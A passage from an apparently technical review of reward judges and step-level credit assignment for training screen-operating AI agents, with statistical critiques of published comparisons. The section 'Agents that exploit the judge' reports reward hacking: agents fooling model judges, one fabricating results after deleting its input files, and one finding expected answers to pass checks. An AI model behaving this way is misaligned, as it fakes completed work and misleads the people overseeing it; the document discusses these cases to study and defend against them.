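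When Li and colleagues accepted an episode only if every milestone passed, the judge identified only 5% of the successful episodes. Agents often complete a task despite failing a step, so OS-Themis needs a final model to weigh all the evidence.

### Why an imperfect judge can still work

UI-TARS-2 was trained partly on its own judgments. For open-ended web tasks, the model judged finished episodes from their full text history and last five screenshots. On 300 episodes labelled by people, its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, was 83.8. It accepted relatively many failures as successes, but training still improved the agent, including on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where scripts check the results.

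The developers suggest that failed episodes contain many correct steps. When the judge wrongly accepts one of these episodes, those steps are correctly credited, and this outweighs the credit given to the mistakes.

This explains part of the result at most. Suppose the judge accepts successes with probability $d$ and failures with probability $f$, regardless of how the agent succeeded or failed. An action with true success rate $Q$ then has an expected reward of

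$$dQ+f(1-Q)=f+(d-f)Q.$$

The constant $f$ is the same for every action, so it cancels when the trainer compares actions. The advantages keep their signs but shrink to $d-f$ times their true size, which is 80% with the 90% and 10% rates above. Training therefore still goes in the right direction on average, even though half of the rewarded episodes are failures. This would be true even if failed episodes contained few correct steps.

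Step scores become unreliable when the judge favours a particular kind of failure. Suppose the task is to turn on dark mode. The judge accepts 90% of episodes in which the agent does this, but it always accepts a change of font size because the display looks different. On the Display screen, tapping the dark mode toggle then earns 0.9 on average and changing the font size earns 1, so the agent learns to change the font size. The steps that led to the Display screen also get credit, as the developers describe, but that doesn't correct the last step.

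Manual inspection of UI-TARS-2's rewards found no substantial signs that the agent was exploiting the judge, which suggests that the judge mostly avoided repeatedly rewarding the same type of mistake. Training one agent with randomly placed false positives and another with the same number concentrated on one type of mistake would test more directly whether concentrated errors do more harm than random ones.

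Random errors still add noise, especially with GRPO. If all eight rollouts of a task fail, a perfect checker gives no training signal, but a judge that accepts 10% of failures will accept at least one of them 57% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO strongly reinforces that failure and penalises the other seven.

For this reason, Li and colleagues prefer a stricter judge once recall is high enough. A judge that accepts 80% of successes but only 2% of failures gives an average signal of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.80 from the judge above, with less noise. At a 10% success rate, switching to the stricter judge would help about as much as collecting 60% more rollouts.

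Training results are consistent with this. Agents built on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 51.3% and 54.7% on AndroidWorld when trained with OS-Themis. They reached 46.1% and 51.7% with ZeroGUI, a simpler judge that used the same 235-billion-parameter model. OS-Themis had both higher recall and higher precision, so the comparison doesn't show how much strictness contributed.

### Judging from video

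In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withhold the agent's own claims of success from their judge, ExeVRM, which receives only the instruction and a video with one frame per step. To fit long episodes into memory at high resolution, they discard large plain areas and parts of the screen that haven't changed.

The ExeVRM team had many recordings of successes but few of failures, so they made more failure examples by pairing a successful recording with a different, plausible instruction that it didn't satisfy. The eight-billion-parameter version of ExeVRM was right on 84.7% of 789 test episodes, with 82.9% precision and 87.7% recall. Seed-2.0 Pro, a general model from ByteDance, scored 80.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 75.0%.

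ExeVRM loses its lead on the part of the test that uses agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks, where the failures were real. It scored 82.5% there, level with GPT-5.2 and behind Seed-2.0 Pro at 85.1%. This part covers only ten tasks, but it is the closest to what a judge would see in training. ExeVRM's overall figures also imply that it marks about 18% of failed episodes as successes. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, nearly two-thirds of the rewarded episodes would be failures.

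ExeVRM can also mark when an episode first went wrong, and its answers overlapped more with human annotations than the other tested models' answers did. A trainer could use this to avoid penalizing the steps before the mistake, such as D's first two. The trainer would still need to be careful about penalizing later steps, because an agent may respond sensibly after going wrong.

### Agents that exploit the judge

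None of the screen-agent studies discussed here documents an agent learning to fool its judge. Li and colleagues call this risk semantic reward hacking, but they did not observe it. The clearest cases come from other kinds of agent.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on an object-assembly task with a vision-language model as the judge. The agent's reward rose because the judge kept accepting unfinished work, but the agent never completed the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system for finding software defects that raised its score by changing its wording, without becoming more precise at finding them. The judge agreed with people on 80% of the small set used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

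The usual reply is to have a program check the result. A script that reads the saved form from a database isn't affected by how complete the form looks on screen. *Tmax* (2026) reports two clear attempts at cheating by an agent that works in a text terminal, both of which scored 0. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and made up the results.

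Executable checks can also be gamed or too lenient. An agent in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* found the expected answers and used them to pass. It was caught because it also passed a test that no honest agent could pass. The automatic scripts tested in *VeriCUA* accepted failed episodes about as often as the model judge did.

Trainers can combine a judge with programmed checks. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a paper on agents that call software tools, warns that if a judge looks for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could satisfy it by running the same test over and over. It adds programmed checks that penalise such behaviour but never give a positive reward, so the agent can't earn reward by exploiting them.

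A judge can also become less reliable as the agent changes. Hu and colleagues describe two methods that address this. ProRe has the judge probe the live environment for evidence, and WebRL trains its judge on episodes from the current agent. Hu and colleagues still consider keeping a judge reliable through long training an open problem. A judge's high score on episodes collected before training is weak evidence that it will catch new kinds of failure that appear during training.

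## Whether finer credit beats more rollouts

If step scores are sometimes wrong, a developer might do better to ignore them and pay for more rollouts, because chance errors in outcome-based credit average out over many rollouts. *Qwen-CUA* shows how well an agent can learn from an outcome shared by all its steps when its developers have enough tasks and machines.

Others argue that long tasks need a separate signal for each step. *PRO-CUA* describes trajectory-level credit as often suboptimal for long computer tasks. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) goes further, arguing that outcome-only rewards leave most turns unsupervised. That overstates the problem, because outcome-only training updates every step, though it gives good and bad steps in a rollout the same update.

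Zhang found no paper that systematically answers whether a fixed computing budget is better used for finer credit or more rollouts, and conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as episodes get longer.

### How many rollouts a better estimate is worth

Suppose a trainer wants to estimate the advantage of one step. Using outcomes alone, each rollout gives an estimate with standard deviation $\sigma$. A judge or critic gives a steadier estimate, with standard deviation $s$, but it has a bias $b$ and makes each rollout cost $c$ times as much. If the budget pays for $N$ outcome-only rollouts through that step, the mean squared errors are

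$$E_{\text{outcome}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N},\qquad E_{\text{finer}}=b^2+\frac{c\,s^2}{N}.$$

In the earlier example, $\sigma$ was 0.4 for opening Display. If $s=0.2$, $b=0.1$ and $c=2$, the typical errors (the square roots of these quantities) are:

| Budget, in outcome-only rollouts | Outcome only | Finer credit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

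With these invented figures, finer credit is better than more rollouts on a small budget but worse on a large one. Both sides could therefore be right about their own circumstances. DigiRL's step scores helped when the agent collected only about 1,000 new rollouts, while Qwen-CUA did well without step scores when it had up to two million rollouts.

GiGPO doesn't fit this pattern because it needs no second model and adds almost no computation. But when rollouts are few, it can give far too much credit to a rare action that happens to succeed, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*. Suppose that in eight visits to Settings, the agent opens Display seven times and succeeds once, and opens Network once and succeeds by luck. Without discounting, GiGPO gives Network a step advantage of $+1.73$ and Display an average of $-0.25$. Li and colleagues reduce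 the credit for actions with few visits and give less weight to screens where the same action leads to very different results.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, also reduce unreliable step credit. They scale it according to how much of the variation in returns comes from the action itself and how much comes from later events. In the simplest version of this calculation, the scaling factor is

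$$\alpha=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}.$$

In the earlier Settings example, with success rates of 80% through Display and 30% through Network, $\alpha=0.06/0.24=25\%$. If turning on dark mode is only the first part of a longer task, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing the rest whatever it did at Settings, the success rates fall to 16% and 6%, and $\alpha$ falls to about 2%.

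The final outcome of the longer task contains much less information about the choice at Settings, and comparing visits to the same screen doesn't restore it. A good judge could still recognise that Display was the right choice. Longer tasks may therefore strengthen the case for judges and critics, but not for methods that compare final outcomes.

### What a fair test holds equal

A fair comparison changes how the trainer assigns credit and keeps everything else the same:

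| Held equal | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Base model | A method may help a weak agent but not a strong one |
| Tasks | Extra or better-chosen tasks can raise scores by themselves |
| Environment steps | Equal numbers of rollouts can take very different amounts of machine time |
| Judge calls | A judge adds knowledge as well as computation |
| Total compute | The outcome-only agent could use the same money for more practice |
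| History window | An agent that sees more of the episode can make better choices |
| Number of seeds | Two runs of the same method can end with different scores |

(A seed sets the random choices in a training run, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much its result depends on luck.)

Environment steps are a better unit than rollouts because the environment takes up most of the time. In their STEP experiments, Chen and colleagues timed a batch of 256 rollouts containing 3,856 steps, and the model's computation took only a small fraction of the total.

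Judge calls are harder to equalise because outcome-only training doesn't use any. The simplest solution is to measure the compute they use and give the outcome-only agent that much more for rollouts. Shang and colleagues collected eight rollouts per task with at most 30 steps each, so the interaction budget is clear, but their 27-billion-parameter judge used additional compute.

### A gain of three tasks

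In *ClawGUI*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the two-billion-parameter phone agent MAI-UI-2B with GRPO and, separately, with GiGPO, using 64 phone emulators and eight rollouts per task. They tested the agents on the 117 MobileWorld tasks that require only the screen, with a limit of 50 steps. MAI-UI-2B completed 11.1% of the tasks before this training, 14.5% after GRPO and 17.1% after GiGPO.

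These percentages correspond to 13, 17 and 20 tasks, so GiGPO's lead over GRPO is three tasks. If we treat the two test results as independent, their difference has a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% interval from about −7 to +12 points.

Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but Tang and colleagues give only the totals. At best for GiGPO, its agent solved all 17 of the tasks the GRPO agent solved and three more. Even then, if the two agents were equally good, all three differences would favour the same agent 25% of the time. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, and Tang and colleagues report only one score for each method. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points would require about 3,200 independent attempts with each agent, or 27 times the number of tasks in the benchmark.

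The comparison also seems to change the reward. Tang and colleagues list a binary episode reward for GRPO and a dense reward for GiGPO. In their system, a 72-billion-parameter judge model scores whether each action helped, based on the screens before and after it. The gain could therefore come from information in the judge's scores, from GiGPO's comparisons between visits to the same screen, or both.

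The judge could also add a lot of computation. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports an average of 27.8 steps for MobileWorld, compared with 14.3 for AndroidWorld. At that length, eight rollouts of each of eight tasks would need about 1,800 calls to a judge 36 times the size of the agent. Three tasks are too few to support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that their result confirms the importance of fine-grained credit.

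### Larger gains in other comparisons

*The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) reports larger differences. Its method, gated hindsight distillation, uses a teacher with access to information from after an action, such as the next screenshot, to guide the agent. The table compares it with GRPO and supervised training:

| | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised | 46.6% | 29.7% |
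| with GRPO | 47.1% ± 0.7 | 31.9% ± 1.1 |
| with hindsight distillation | 52.7% ± 1.5 | 43.1% ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, supervised | 59.1% | 39.1% |
| with GRPO | 61.4% ± 1.1 | 37.4% ± 0.4 |
| with hindsight distillation | 66.5% ± 0.7 | 54.1% ± 1.1 |

The leads over GRPO range from 5 to 17 points, well beyond the reported spreads. But GRPO beat supervised training by little more than two points at best and did worse in one case, so these agents had gained little from outcome rewards. A GRPO agent with several times as many rollouts might have narrowed the gap. The teacher also adds information that the final outcome doesn't contain, so the gain doesn't come only from dividing the same reward more accurately.

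*Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) presents a method that accounts for episode length when it contrasts attempts. It reports a 2.8% improvement over GRPO on OSWorld within 50 training iterations for an eight-billion-parameter model. That lead may mean only that the agent learns faster, and GRPO could still catch up later.

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches both the training budget and the interaction budget. Its agents use visual tools to work through series of images, for example to read text, count objects or measure poses, but they don't operate apps. For each task, a program lists the subgoals and which of them depend on others. After every action, the agent gets a reward for any increase in the share of subgoals completed and a penalty for errors.

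The seven-billion-parameter model fully completed 60.0% of 200 test episodes, compared with 48.5% after outcome-only GRPO. For the three-billion-parameter model, the figures were 20.5% and 15.5%. If the results are treated as independent, the 95% intervals for the gain are about +2 to +21 points for the larger model and −3 to +13 points for the smaller one.

This is good evidence that accurate step rewards can be more useful than outcome rewards for the same amount of interaction. However, the program checks after every action for the specific evidence each task requires. To do the same for screen agents, a developer would have to write such checks for every task or rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

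### Whether the gain grows with length

None of the GUI studies discussed here compares coarse and fine credit on live tasks of different lengths. The SOLAR-RL experiments come closest. SOLAR-RL beat GRPO by a wider margin on longer recorded tasks, which fits Zhang's conjecture, but the margin was in step accuracy rather than completed tasks.

*MobileRL* (2025) measures task completion on AndroidWorld, with tasks grouped by length (up to 10 steps, 11 to 20, 21 to 30, and more than 30), and finds larger gains from reinforcement learning on the more complex tasks. However, it compares agents before and after training, not two ways of assigning credit. Complex tasks also leave more room for improvement, because agents usually start with lower success rates on them.

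Evidence about very long tasks is even scarcer. According to Zhang, evaluations of current credit assignment methods use episodes of 5 to 30 turns, far shorter than Qwen-CUA's episodes on OSWorld 2.0.

### When training scores rise alone

Better credit assignment can also improve an agent only on the tasks it practises. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, on 32 OSWorld tasks. The agent read an accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen, and wrote code to move the mouse and type. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per task and 32 virtual desktops running at once.

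The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on the validation tasks barely changed. Cao and colleagues suggest that OSWorld was too hard for the model and that what it learned did not generalise. They note that ARPO's gains also largely disappeared on held-out tasks.

This experiment doesn't test finer credit, but more accurate step scores could have raised the training reward faster without helping on new tasks. More rollouts of the same 32 tasks could have done the same. If the problem was a lack of variety in the tasks, the agent needed more of them.

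In the same paper, Cao and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a larger set of tasks. They trained a 32-billion-parameter programming agent on 4,500 software problems, also with outcome rewards. Its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. The agent also improved slightly on other kinds of tasks, such as the web tasks in WebArena, where its score rose from 15.8% to 17.0%. The model, tools and amount of training all differed from those in the desktop experiment, so the comparison doesn't show how much the number of tasks mattered.

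### What published comparisons leave out

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment reported in their full text. The papers cover reinforcement learning for language models generally, including mathematical reasoning, and are not a random sample, so the counts don't describe GUI research in particular.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with an episode-level method | 40 |
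| A test that isolates the credit assignment method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
| Only some of these matched | 21 |
| A direct numerical measure of the method's extra cost | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most papers include the right kind of comparison, but fewer than half fully match the conditions between methods. Only about a quarter repeat the training, which is needed to tell a better method from a lucky run. These counts measure how well papers report their experiments, so a method may work even if its paper leaves something out.

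### Why leaderboards can't settle it

Leaderboards can mislead about credit assignment because the agents they compare also differ in size, data and supervised training. In *The Next Screenshot Knows*, the supervised Qwen3-VL-8B agent scored 59.1% on AndroidWorld, higher than the 52.7% scored by the Qwen2.5-VL-7B agent trained with hindsight distillation. Distillation improved both models, but the choice of starting model mattered more than the training method.

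The same model can get different scores in different papers. Tang and colleagues list MAI-UI-8B at 19.7% on MobileWorld, while *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reports a leaderboard score of 27.5% and a score of 26.3% from its own three-seed rerun. The papers may have used different tasks, although both report 12.8% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Either way, the gap between the two papers' scores for MAI-UI-8B is more than twice GiGPO's lead over GRPO in ClawGUI.

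### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would vary task length and credit assignment separately. Researchers could use phone and desktop apps that they control, with programs to check the final state. They could build tasks of roughly 10, 30 and 90 steps by combining one, three or nine subtasks of similar length.

Longer tasks would normally have lower success rates, making it hard to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. To start with a success rate of about 40% at every length, researchers could build tasks from one, three or nine subtasks that the agent completes 40%, 74% or 90% of the time, respectively, because $0.74^3$ and $0.90^9$ are both about 0.4. No task should depend on a screenshot that the agent can no longer see, or the experiment would also test memory.

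All the agents would start from the same model and have the same history window. They would differ as follows:

| Version | Training tasks per length | Rollouts per task | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | 500 | 8 | final outcome |
| Larger groups | 500 | 16 | final outcome |
| More tasks | 2,000 | 8 | final outcome |
| Same-screen comparison | 500 | 8 | GiGPO with the final outcome only |
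| Step judge | 500 | 8 | final outcome and judge's scores |
| Shuffled judge | 500 | 8 | final outcome and shuffled scores |

The shuffled version would keep each rollout's judge scores but assign them to its steps at random. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) proposes this kind of control. It argues that when a checker sees only the final state, spreading credit over enough of the necessary steps matters more than choosing exactly where to put it. If shuffled scores worked as well as the originals, the judge's gain would not come from identifying the right steps.

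Each version would train five times at each task length, for 400,000 environment steps per run. That allows about 40,000 rollouts of the short tasks or 4,400 of the longest. The researchers would compare scores after 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 steps to see whether an early lead lasts. They would then continue the outcome-only runs until they had cost as much in total as the runs with the judge. If the judge raised the cost per step by 50%, the outcome-only runs would continue to 600,000 steps.

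The final test would use 400 new tasks at each length, in apps the agents had not practised on. Each version would make 2,000 attempts at each length. If success rates are near 50% and repeated runs differ by about two points, the 95% interval for each gain would extend about four points either way. The interval for the change in gain between two lengths would extend about six points either way, so the experiment could miss a small effect of length.

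The 90 runs would be expensive but feasible. At five seconds per step, the first 400,000 steps of every run would take about 50,000 machine-hours, or eight days on 256 virtual machines. The models would add to the cost.

If the judge's lead at equal cost grew with task length and shuffling its scores removed that lead, the result would strongly support finer credit for long tasks. If the version with more tasks did best at every length, developers would do better to spend their money on new tasks. If the judge led after 50,000 steps but not after 400,000, finer credit would mainly be useful to developers who can't afford many rollouts.
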